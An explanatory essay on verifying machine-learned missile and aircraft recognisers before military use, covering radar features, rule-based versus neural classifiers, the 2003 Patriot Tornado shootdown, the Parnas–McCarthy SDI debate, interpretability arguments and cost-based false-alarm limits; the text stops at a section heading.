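# Verifying machine-learned recognition of missiles before military use

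## What a missile recogniser is and where its knowledge comes from

Automatic target recognition is the military name for recognising objects in sensor data by machine. A radar, camera or infrared sensor measures an object, and a program called the recogniser assigns the object to a class, such as cruise missile, fighter or airliner. Armed forces use recognisers in air defence, in early warning of attack and in the analysis of satellite and aerial images. In air defence, a wrong class can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft or let a missile through.

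Engineers can give a recogniser its knowledge in two ways. The first is to write the knowledge down, traditionally as if-then rules obtained from specialists. A program that makes decisions by applying such stored knowledge of a field is called a knowledge-based system, and the older term "expert system" means roughly the same. The second is to have a program extract the knowledge from examples that have already been classified. This learned knowledge sometimes consists of readable rules, but in a neural network it consists of numerical weights, often millions of them.

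Written rules were once the dominant approach. AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO symposium in Lisbon, covers 31 application papers, only five of which concerned neural networks. The symposium's evaluator wrote that verification and validation methods had to improve before anyone could prove to users that the technology worked. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, July 2026) describes models trained on data as the prevailing approach to classifying aerial targets. With this change, engineers lost some of the checks they had used on rules.

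### Four recognition tasks

In air defence, the task is to tell an incoming missile from an aircraft. The usual sensor is radar, which sends out radio pulses and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, and the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Repeated measurements build up a track that shows the object's altitude, descent and turns. Spinning or vibrating parts add smaller frequency shifts, known as the micro-Doppler signature. According to *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of UAVs* (2024), the popular radar methods for classifying drones use that signature and the strength of the echo.

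Patriot, a US air-defence system, performed this task in 2003 with criteria that people had programmed into it. On 22 March of that year, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado over Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and shot it down, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features that Patriot analysed.

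In missile defence, the problem is instead to tell a warhead from a decoy. A ballistic missile can release light decoys along with its warhead. Above the atmosphere, there is no air resistance to slow the lighter objects, so a balloon and a warhead follow much the same path. Speed and altitude, which help to separate missiles from airliners, therefore do not help here. The remaining clues are how an object spins or wobbles, its size and shape in high-resolution radar data, and how its temperature changes in infrared. Attackers design their decoys with these clues in mind.

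Image analysts have to find missiles and launchers in photographs and radar images of wide areas. In a photograph, brightness and colour come from reflected light. In a radar image, brightness is the strength of the radio echo from each patch of ground, and the radar builds the image from many pulses sent as its aircraft or satellite moves. Radar images can therefore show the ground at night and through cloud, but they look strange to an untrained eye. A smooth metal plate looks very bright when it faces the radar and nearly black when it is tilted away, so turning a vehicle by a few degrees can change the whole pattern. A related technique, inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR), relies on the rotation of the object itself. *An Automatic Ship Classification System for ISAR Imagery* (Menon, Boudreau and Kolodzy, 1993) describes a ship classifier for ISAR images that discards frames that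 are too noisy or contain no target, and can report an ambiguous ship as "unknown".

Early warning starts with detecting launches. Infrared sensors on satellites pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and the recogniser uses the spot's brightness, movement and changes over time to classify it as a missile, a space launch, a fire or sunlight glinting off cloud. The exhaust plume lasts only for the few minutes that the engine burns.

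A good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence about another, since the sensors, the features and the possible confusions all differ.

### From signal to class

This section and later ones use an invented example in which an air-defence radar tracks 10,000 objects, 10 of which are missiles. One of the 10 is a cruise missile flying at an altitude of 60 metres and a speed of 240 metres per second, far from any airbase.

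The signal processor first turns the echoes into features, the few numbers used to make the decision. Altitude and speed come from the track. Radar cross section, in square metres, measures how strongly the object reflects radio energy back to the radar. In *Radar Target Recognition Based on Machine Learning*, Motyka, Nasalska and colleagues give 1 to 10 square metres for tactical aircraft, more than 10 for bombers and 0.1 to 1 for stealth aircraft. These ranges are rough guides, because the cross section of a single object can vary by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more, depending on factors such as the angle of view and the radar's wavelength.

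In a rule-based system, the program then sorts each number into a band and looks for a rule that fits. In *Development and Performance Analysis of a Class of Intelligent Target Recognition Algorithms*, Tillman and Arabshahi built such a system for four classes of aircraft. They divided altitude, speed, radar cross section and distance from the nearest airbase into four bands each, from very low to high. For the invented cruise missile, an engineer could write a similar rule that very low altitude, high speed, very low cross section and a long distance from any base together mean "cruise missile".

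A neural network can take in the same four numbers. Each of its units multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after setting negative sums to zero. Later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before, and the last layer produces one score per class. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values, feeds in an example of known class, measures how far the scores are from the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It goes through the whole set of examples this way many times.

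| Form of knowledge | What a person finds on opening the program |
|---|---|
| One rule, adapted from Tillman and Arabshahi | IF altitude = medium AND speed = high AND cross section = low AND distance from base = low, THEN fighter |
| One unit of a network (invented weights) | output = max(0, 0.83 × altitude − 1.42 × speed + 0.07 × cross section + 0.51 × distance − 0.29) |

Both lines can be inspected. A specialist can dispute the rule, for instance by pointing out that some bombers also fly fast at medium altitude, but cannot judge whether 0.83 should have been 0.79, because the number has no meaning in terms of aircraft until it is combined with all the others. It is a separate question whether an approving official should therefore demand some further understanding of the network.

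Learned knowledge can be transparent. Motyka and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching series of threshold tests in which each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule. They chose it partly for its clarity, although their first plot of the whole tree was unreadable and they needed another tool to display it. Some designs combine learned knowledge with written rules. Bhutia and colleagues feed short stretches of a target's track to four trained classifiers (two sorts of neural network, a support vector machine and a decision tree), combine the outputs to identify the target's type, and then apply written rules to infer whether the target is hostile.

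Many recognisers also give a stated confidence, meaning a probability that their answer is right. A network commonly calculates it by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each class score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the invented cruise missile receives scores of 2 for missile, 1 for fighter and 0 for airliner. The powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the recogniser reports "missile" with a stated confidence of 67%, against 24% for fighter and 9% for airliner. The percentages add up to 100% whatever the input, so even an object of a type absent from training gets a class and a percentage. The 67% is trustworthy only if about two in three of the answers given with that figure are correct, which can only be established by testing.

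Plain rules assign an object to a class but give no measure of confidence. *Expert system technology for the military*, a journal article, describes several methods of handling uncertainty in expert systems, including certainty factors and fuzzy sets, which allow an object to belong to a class to some degree. In one fuzzy version of their system, Tillman and Arabshahi rated how well each measurement fitted each class, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used the lowest rating as the class's score. An object whose four measurements fit "fighter" at 0.2, 0.75, 0.34 and 0.82 scores 0.2 as a fighter. The system then chooses the class with the highest score. These scores rank the classes, but they are not probabilities that the classification is correct.

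### How engineers checked expert systems

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995), a draft handbook for road engineers, distinguishes verification from validation, and the distinction applies equally to weapons. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that a system which meets them does what its users need in real use. In general statements, "verification" often covers both. Verification needs a testable requirement. The handbook gives "understand speech" as an example of a bad requirement for a speech recognition system, and "recognise missiles" would have the same problem.

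In the Tornado case, the RAF's board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria were very broad because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It also found that the Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent. Nothing in the board's findings suggests that the computer departed from its criteria, but the criteria were wrong for the place. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

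Verifying a set of rules included two checks that an engineer could do on paper. Consistency means that no combination of facts leads to contradictory conclusions, and completeness means that every possible combination leads to some conclusion. Four features with four bands each give 256 combinations, few enough to check one by one. Larger systems took more work, but when the handbook's team analysed an expert system for road maintenance with 327 rules, they found programming errors that its developers and users had not known about. For validation, engineers compared the system's conclusions with those of experts and with historical cases. They could also ask experts whether single items of its knowledge were true or false.

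These checks had limits. Tillman and Arabshahi made their rules cover every combination, but the system still classified only about 75% of 100 test cases correctly. They attributed the errors to the sharp boundaries between bands, because aircraft of different classes overlap in speed and altitude. Their two fuzzy versions, which allow for overlap, reached 94% and 99%. The Federal Highway Administration conceded that most expert systems had not been adequately tested.

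A neural network can be tested against known cases and experts' answers in the same way as a rule-based system. Any trained network passes checks for consistency and completeness, even if its weights are replaced with random ones, because it computes exactly one set of scores for any input and so has no contradictions or gaps. In a rule-based system, an expert can read each rule and remove a bad one before the first test. A network's knowledge can't be read piece by piece, so the tester has to discover the equivalent fault from its behaviour.

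### The two errors

For the question "missile or not?", each answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Recogniser's answer: missile | Recogniser's answer: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is a missile** | correct detection | miss |
| **Object is not a missile** | false alarm | correct rejection |

The loss of the Tornado began with a false alarm. In the invented example, the upper row holds 10 objects and the lower row 9,990, so there can be at most 10 misses but thousands of false alarms. This imbalance matters when setting limits for the two errors. A single accuracy figure, such as the 75% above, combines them. It can also include mistakes that are neither misses nor false alarms, such as confusing one type of cruise missile with another.

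### Why the public evidence is thin

Motyka and colleagues presented one of the few public studies with named missiles at a Ukrainian workshop in 2023. Their decision tree had to tell the AGM-86C from the Taurus KEPD 350, so the only error they could observe was mistaking one missile for the other. The data were calculated radar cross sections for 361 directions per missile, half a degree apart from nose to tail, at two radar frequencies and two polarisations (orientations of the radio wave). They held back a third of the 722 rows for testing, and the tree named the right missile in 84.52% of the test rows, where guessing would give about 50%. Because the data include no aircraft and the test rows come from the same calculation as the training rows, the result gives no false-alarm or miss rate for an air-defence radar.

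Motyka and colleagues had little choice. They state that data on the radar cross sections of the missiles in any state's arsenal are top secret, and their own data files are not public either. The secrecy makes sense, because a defender who knows how a missile appears on radar can tune a recogniser to it. Real flights are also rare and expensive, and enemy missiles are not available for trials.

Researchers respond by generating data. Bhutia and colleagues found no public data set, so they generated data for eight target types, and they report 88% accuracy for target type. Earlier studies of the related problem of inferring a target's intent each used their own simulated battles, features and labels, so their results are hard to compare.

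The other response is to study something less secret. Much published work on military radar images uses MSTAR, a collection of images of tanks, trucks and other ground vehicles that US defence agencies gathered in the 1990s. It is a reasonable substitute for finding mobile launchers, which are also vehicles and raise the same difficulties of viewing angle and background, but a poor one for warheads and decoys. If researchers find a fault in a tank recogniser, they have good reason to look for the same fault in a missile recogniser, but they have to measure the error rate again on missiles.

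## Why a recogniser should be understood before use, and the case against requiring it

Test flights can show how often a recogniser misses particular missiles on particular routes. An approving official also needs to know how it will perform against an enemy who has adapted after studying it or losing missiles to it. Some computer scientists and weapons testers hold that testing alone cannot establish this, and that somebody must understand how a recogniser decides before anyone relies on it. Others reply that people safely use many well-tested things that nobody can explain.

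### The argument in four premises

The case for understanding comes from several authors, none of whom puts it in exactly this form:

1. An enemy chooses much of what the recogniser will face, and can change it after the tests.
2. Testers therefore cannot collect test cases that represent what the recogniser will face.
3. A test result carries over to an untested case only if there is some reason to expect the same performance there.
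4. That reason has to come from knowing what the recogniser's decisions rest on.

If all four hold, an official should not approve a recogniser until someone knows what its decisions rest on.

The first two premises apply to misses more than to false alarms. In the invented example, most of the objects that are not missiles are presumably ordinary traffic, whose pilots have no reason to imitate a missile. A tester can record such traffic for months and estimate the false-alarm rate from it, although war changes the traffic too. The enemy, however, decides how the 10 missiles fly. An enemy can also provoke false alarms by sending cheap decoys that look like missiles, to make the defender waste interceptors.

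The invented cruise missile flies at an altitude of 60 metres and a speed of 240 metres per second. If every missile in the trials flew below 100 metres, a recogniser could find them all by relying mainly on altitude. The enemy could then program the next missile to fly at 10,000 metres along an airliner route, where 240 metres per second is an ordinary speed. Radar could see the missile from much further away at that height, but the recogniser would class it as an airliner. A tester could not predict this miss from the trial results alone, but could predict it without another flight if they knew that altitude dominated the decision.

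Premises 3 and 4 are close to the position of *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide for military testers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. It starts from the fact that there are usually far too many situations to test them all, so testers have to try some and generalise. The better they understand what makes the system's behaviour change, the further they can generalise from each tested case and the less data they need. Aircraft testers can generalise far because they have a good theory of aerodynamics. They fly near the edges of the range of speeds and altitudes that the theory predicts to be safe, and infer that the aircraft is safe in between.

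Porter and colleagues also compare a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Both decide whether something is a target. Nobody needs new test methods for a pressure-operated mine, because everyone knows that weight sets it off and can infer without a trial that it cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one. A tester of the robot would first have to find out which criteria it uses. Engineers ordinarily test a system by varying the factors that they know to matter, but with a learned system the factor they vary may only be correlated with whatever causes the decision.

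Premise 4 is the most open to challenge, since a tester might have other reasons for confidence, such as a red team's failure to defeat the recogniser. A red team is a group of specialists who play the enemy, in this case by searching for flight profiles that the recogniser misses. If capable people search for months and find none, that is evidence about untested cases, and it requires no knowledge of the weights. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the red team is as resourceful as the real enemy and has as much time. Porter and colleagues recommend comparing how quickly opponents find ways to exploit a system with how quickly its developers can respond. Red-teaming weakens premise 4 without removing the need for it, because the enemy can go on searching after the red team stops.

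### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted understandable machines for a somewhat different reason. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) worried about the person who supervises a system while it is running. They used the term "human window" for the range of designs whose reasoning and stored information are both on a scale that people can follow.

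A program can fall outside this window by being too shallow or too deep. A program that looks up every answer in an enormous table is too shallow, because the only available explanation is that the answer is in the table. One that searches through millions of possibilities is too deep, because no one could digest a printout of all its steps. A neural network works differently but has the same problem as the deep program, since a complete list of its multiplications doesn't explain why it gave its answer.

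The main example comes from chess. In 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories demonstrated a program that stored the best move for each of about four million positions in the ending of king and queen against king and rook. With best play, the side with the queen wins from nearly every position. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the program and failed to win after many attempts. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which chess players learn never to do, and neither the program nor Thompson could explain any of its moves.

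Michie and Johnston then imagined two supervisors of an automated factory or defence system that does the equivalent of separating king and rook. The supervisors must decide whether this is a malfunction or a brilliant move, with no explanation from the system. In air defence, they wrote, if a warning system suddenly reports twenty Russian missiles, the officer in charge must be able to ask "What makes you think that?" before pushing the button. A useful answer would give the officer something to check. *The Importance of Explainability*, a web page by Ireson-Paine that quotes Michie on this subject, lists moonrise, swans, solar flares and circuit errors among the past causes of false warnings. An officer who learns that a warning rests on a single large echo near the horizon can at least check whether the moon is rising there.

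Michie's *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) already treated intelligibility as a further aim of machine learning, alongside making a program's information more accurate or cheaper. By 1984 he and Johnston were willing to accept worse performance in exchange for intelligibility, because the cost of machines keeps falling while the cost of people does not. They also thought authorities might one day refuse to certify a system on which many people depend if its strategies were too complex to follow.

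They thought a black box was harmless for simple or moderately complex tasks, and objected to one only for problems too hard for a machine to handle without a human partner and for matters of life and death. Their evidence that opacity does harm in such cases is weak. They mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save lives but could not explain its conclusions, and which doctors used only under pressure from their superiors. This suggests that people may reject a good system they cannot question, but it does not show that the system was unsafe.

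### Parnas and McCarthy on missile defence

The premises about the enemy come mainly from David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US programme to develop a defence against ballistic missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas pointed out that anyone writing software to control weapons must make assumptions about the enemy's weapons. Those assumptions determine how the software recognises targets, how often it takes measurements and how it filters out noise. He argued that subtle but fatal errors are likely if the enemy can change some of the facts on the day of battle. He added that realistic testing would be impossible before the system was needed, and that the battle would be too short for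 the kind of repairs programmers often made to other military software in the field.

Parnas also asked whether any human could look at missiles in ballistic flight and reliably tell the warheads from the decoys, and he clearly thought not. If he was right, engineers had no expertise to copy into rules and no expert whose answers could serve as a check. Machine learning partly avoids this difficulty, since training may find a pattern that no expert has noticed. But it still needs correctly labelled examples, and the defender does not have these for an enemy's newest decoys.

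Parnas disagreed with Michie about readable rules, and trusted rule-based programs even less than badly organised conventional ones. He wrote that the rules experts give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that developers patch them by adding a rule whenever a new case goes wrong. Each rule may be clear even though nobody can predict what the whole collection will do.

Parnas described a good reason for generalising from tests. Traditional engineers work largely with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output, so a few tests and some mathematics can rule out surprises between the tested inputs. Conventional software lacks this property. A neural network of the kind described earlier is strictly a continuous function, but that gives little assurance, because its scores can change very steeply over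 a short distance and the reported class flips when one score overtakes another.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a reply within weeks. *Computing for SDI* (1985) is a set of notes and draft passages with the addresses of two members of Congress attached. McCarthy's central claim was that "no law of computer science" prevents even the most complex program from working reliably, including one that nobody can test in wartime conditions. He argued that programmers could build simulated environments more demanding than the real one and prove parts of the program correct. He cited AT&T's electronic telephone switching software as a precedent, putting it at about 10 million instructions, the size then expected for SDI. He said the software worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it end to end.

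McCarthy was right that the critics had no impossibility theorem. But the telephone example does not address Parnas's point about recognition, because callers do not redesign their calls to defeat the exchange. Simulation has a related weakness, because a simulated enemy uses only the tactics and decoys that the programmers have thought of. McCarthy saw part of this problem and wrote that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, but the draft gives no method for doing so.

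His two better points were that the attacker's decoys and other aids would also depend on software that is hard to debug, so surprise would not all be on one side, and that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. Adams's 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, traces some of the dispute to disagreement over what counted as success. Parnas took President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" literally, whereas Danny Cohen, who chaired the advisory panel, counted any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. Lowering the goal makes the system easier to build, but an official still has to know whether it will stop half of the warheads or none once the enemy has adapted. The SDI system was never built, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so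 no battle ever settled the argument.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

A more recent argument for understanding does not depend on an enemy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes mainly about bail, parole and health care. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a trade secret. She recommends "interpretable" models instead, which are restricted to forms that people can use and check, such as a short list of rules. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues more bluntly that when stakes are high, a single false negative or false positive may be one too many, and that nobody should use a black box unless absolutely necessary.

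Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, which is the obvious objection to requiring them. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of a limited number of meaningful measurements. Her best example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. She reports that a machine-learned list of three rules, using only age and past crimes, is equally accurate. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them.

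Rudin is equally sceptical of adding a second program to explain the black box. If the second program always matched the original, she argues, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even a good match can mislead, because the second program may reach the same answers using different features. Her example is an explanation that attributes a prediction to a defendant's race, when the model used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. For images, a common kind of explanation highlights the regions that influenced the answer. Rudin shows a picture of a dog in which the highlighted regions are essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

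Rudin's argument applies well to some missile recognisers and poorly to others. An air-defence recogniser that works from a handful of measurements, such as altitude and speed, uses the kind of data for which she expects interpretable models to lose no accuracy. Tillman and Arabshahi's fuzzy aircraft classifiers were both accurate and readable, which is at least consistent with this. In a radar image, by contrast, no single pixel means anything. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although she holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

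She also writes that she has not yet found an application that required a complete black box. The applications she lists are in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, so they give little guidance about decoys. An approving official could reasonably require the developer of a track-based recogniser to try an interpretable model and report the difference in accuracy. The case for insisting on an interpretable model is much weaker for an image-based recogniser, where it could cause a substantial number of extra misses.

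### Tools that work without an explanation

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the opposite case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of why it works. The evidence that these treatments work justifies using them. London also points out that medicine's causal explanations are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for a trial. If a black box is more accurate than a readable model, choosing the readable one is worse for patients' health. But he says people should use such a system only for the particular tasks on which they have verified its accuracy.

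Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, make the same comparison with medicine. They add that an intervention with a solid record may still fail in a new context because of unknown factors, so they want evidence to be collected continually during use. This caveat matters a great deal in air defence, because the enemy has a motive to create new contexts, which in medicine mostly arise by accident. Air defence also yields less evidence from use, since a radar detects few missiles in war and none in peacetime, while doctors see a great many outcomes.

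Bacteria adapt to antibiotics, much as an enemy adapts to a defence, yet doctors keep using antibiotics safely enough by monitoring resistance and changing drugs. They can do this because failures show up in large numbers of patients, most of whom survive long enough to receive another drug. A defender, however, may learn that the enemy has adapted only when a missile gets through.

Detection dogs are a harder case for anyone who insists on understanding a recogniser before using it. Soldiers and police rely on dogs to find explosives hidden by an opponent who wants to defeat the search, and nobody can inspect a dog's reasons. Yet trainers can test what a dog responds to by hiding explosive without its usual packaging, or packaging without explosive. They can also keep the handler ignorant of the hiding place, in case the dog is taking cues from the handler. The dog remains a black box in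 Rudin's sense even though the trainer knows which smell it is responding to. This suggests that the disagreement is partly about what people mean by understanding.

### What the Red Cross asks for, and Wood's objection

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommends in its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so a recogniser that only advises a crew falls outside the proposed ban.

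The position concerns the weapon's effects and does not require anyone to be able to read the program. Whether a person can foresee those effects depends on the recogniser, where and for how long the weapon operates, and what else is flying there. With a fairly crude recogniser, the effects might be foreseeable over an empty stretch of sea but not near an airport.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, criticises the ICRC and the US Department of Defense for making explainability a consideration in autonomous weapons. He argues that explainability is irrelevant to the many autonomous weapons that contain no artificial intelligence, and trivially easy to achieve in most of those that do, because their programs are simple. For the remaining opaque systems, he thinks explanations help designers and troubleshooters far more than the people who use the weapon. Explanations may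 even do harm if users take their existence as a sign that the system is unlikely to be wrong. He gives more weight to how well people and machines work together, and says he is warning against overrating explanations, not arguing for abandoning them.

Wood's distinction between designers and users has some support. In a report quoted in the Inclusive Design Research Centre's catalogue of publications, FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, judged that the explanation techniques then available were useful mainly for finding bugs, and that more research was needed on whether they help users form an accurate picture of a system. That uncertainty is a serious problem for Michie's officer, who wants an answer while the missiles are supposedly in the air. It weakens premise 4 much less, because Wood thinks explanations are useful to troubleshooters, and a tester looking for faults before approval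 is one of them.

### Three meanings of "understood"

The people in this dispute use "understood" in at least three ways. It can mean that someone can read the recogniser's rules, knows which features its decisions depend on, or knows the limits within which it behaves reliably. The strength of the four-premise argument depends on which meaning is used.

Suppose understanding a recogniser means being able to read its rules. A reader can then work out what it will answer in any case, tested or not, which seems to be what premise 3 calls for. But the reader may still not know whether the answer is right. A rule that very low altitude and high speed mean "cruise missile" is easy to read, but seeing that a missile could fly high takes separate knowledge of missiles and of the enemy. People wrote the classification criteria that Patriot used in 2003, and a British Tornado still fitted them. Rules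 can also be hard to read, as Parnas's complaint about patched programs shows, so testers should measure whether people understand them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* proposes estimating comprehensibility from trials with human participants. A tester could similarly give analysts the rules and a set of new tracks, and count how often they predict the recogniser's answer.

The trainer of a detection dog has no rules to read and can still justify relying on the dog, so readable rules are not necessary either. They are a convenient way to know what a decision rests on, and where Rudin is right that they do not reduce accuracy, there is little reason to do without them. But the argument does not justify making readability a general condition for approval.

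The argument is strongest when "understood" means that someone knows which features drive the decisions. That knowledge allowed the tester in the invented example to foresee the high-flying missile. It also lets the tester ask how easily an enemy could change each feature. An enemy can change a missile's altitude and lose little except some concealment. A small radar reflector can make a missile look as large as an airliner, but making it look smaller requires a redesign. Speed is harder to disguise, because a cruise missile that slows down too much will fall. A recogniser that relies mostly on features that are hard to change deserves more confidence beyond its test cases than one that relies on altitude, even if their test scores are identical. This knowledge need not be complete. Porter and colleagues ask for a model of what drives the decisions that is good enough to give useful predictions,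 and they want testers to check that model as well as the system. Given Rudin's criticism, testers would have to change features deliberately and see how the answers change, because a picture of highlighted regions would not be enough.

If understanding a recogniser means knowing the limits within which it behaves reliably, it is hard to dispute that someone should understand it before use. London accepts something like this requirement when he confines a system to the tasks on which people have verified it, and the ICRC's demand that people be able to predict a weapon's effects comes close to it. The objection from medicine does not count against this requirement, because a drug trial also establishes limits, namely the patients and doses for which a treatment works. Testing alone can establish a recogniser's limits as long as the cases in use resemble those in the trial. If the enemy can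 easily produce a case that does not, the tester also needs to know which features the recogniser relies on to identify those limits.

The defensible requirement is therefore narrower than the one Michie wanted. Before approval, somebody must know the limits within which the recogniser is reliable. If an enemy could easily present it with cases unlike those tested, somebody must also know which features it uses to decide, or the official should treat it as unreliable in such cases. This adds almost nothing to ordinary testing for a recogniser that sorts satellite photographs of a country's own airfields, but it adds a great deal for one that has to separate warheads from decoys, and the findings there may be discouraging. An attacker can enclose the warhead in a balloon like those used as decoys, so a recogniser that depends on outward appearance has a known limit, and its score against earlier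 decoys is no reason to rely on it against a warhead disguised this way.

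## Setting error limits from the cost of each mistake

Before a tester can check a recogniser, someone has to decide how often it may raise a false alarm and how often it may miss a missile. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, since a recogniser that labels more objects as missiles will miss fewer real ones. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does and on how many of the observed objects are missiles.

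### When to treat an object as a missile

Suppose a crew must either fire at an object or leave it alone, and the probability that it is a missile is p. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F, because there is a 1 − p chance that the object is something else. If the crew holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_M. Firing is the cheaper choice when

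(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a false alarm costs 200 units and a miss costs 20, the crew should fire only when p, the probability that the object is a missile, is above 200/220, or about 0.91. Costs like these might apply where the object could be an airliner and a missile could hit only an empty depot. If the costs are reversed, the threshold falls to 20/220, or about 0.09, and the crew should fire at many objects that are probably decoys. This is closer to missile defence, where a false alarm wastes an interceptor on a decoy and a miss lets a warhead through. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the similar example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

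The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an official doesn't have to put a figure on either error. The official only has to say how many misses would be as bad as one false alarm. If nobody does, the developer may set this ratio by accident, because standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy. With two classes, that amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which is correct only if the two errors are equally bad.

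The costs must also be measured from the same baseline, which Elkan shows is easy to get wrong. A data set on German bank loans assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. In air defence, the interceptor is a likely source of the same mistake, because firing uses one up whether or not the target is a missile. Defining each cost as a difference avoids this mistake. C_F is how much worse it is to fire at a harmless object than to leave it alone, and C_M is how much worse it is to leave a missile alone than to fire at it.

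Suppose an interceptor costs 4 units, a missile would do 24 units of damage, and losing an airliner would cost 196. If the interceptor always hits, C_F is 196 + 4 = 200 and C_M is 24 − 4 = 20, as before. If it hits half the time, C_F falls to 98 + 4 = 102 and C_M to 12 − 4 = 8, and the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.93. The right threshold for a recogniser therefore depends partly on the weapon it is used with.

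### From costs to a false-alarm limit

Suppose the recogniser in the invented example, which has 10 missiles among 10,000 objects, detects 99% of missiles and raises a false alarm on 1% of other objects. On average, it reports 9.9 missiles and 99.9 of the 9,990 other objects. About 100 of its 110 alarms are false, so an object that sets off an alarm has only a 9% chance of being a missile.

This recogniser is 99% accurate, but a program that never reported a missile would be 99.9% accurate. Developers can build such a program by accident. Elkan notes that C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, often reduces the tree to one that always predicts the common class when all the other classes are rare.

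If a false alarm costs 200 units and a miss costs 20, a crew that fired on every alarm would incur about 20,000 units. A crew that never fired would incur 200, because all 10 missiles would get through. A crew that fired on every alarm would therefore do far worse than one with no recogniser, even though both of the recogniser's error rates look impressive. If the two costs were reversed, firing on every alarm would cost 2,018 units and never firing would cost 2,000, so the recogniser would make almost no difference.

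Now suppose an official wants 99% of alarms to be true. The 9.9 correct alarms can then be accompanied by only 0.1 false ones. Spread over 9,990 objects, this is a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than before. The general formula is

highest false-alarm rate = detection rate × (missiles ÷ other objects) × (C_M ÷ C_F).

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Threshold for firing | Highest false-alarm rate (10 missiles in 10,000, 99% detection) |
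|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 0.09 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.91 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | about 1 in 100,000 |

An official should require false-alarm rates lower than those listed, because at exactly the listed rate, a crew that fires on every alarm does no better on average than one that never fires. The official should also set a minimum detection rate, because a developer could meet any false-alarm limit by making the recogniser report almost nothing.

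The requirement must also specify whether the error rate is per answer or per object. A recogniser may classify each object again every second, which gives 300 answers for an object in view for five minutes. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 answers would mean a false alarm on about 1 in 333 objects, or about 30 objects in the invented example. In practice, errors on the same object tend to occur together, so testers can't calculate the per-object rate from the per-answer rate and should measure it directly. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes a very large number of trials.

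### Two airliners and a satellite warning

In practice, the units in these calculations stand for very different things, as three well-documented false alarms show. None of them was a failure of a neural network.

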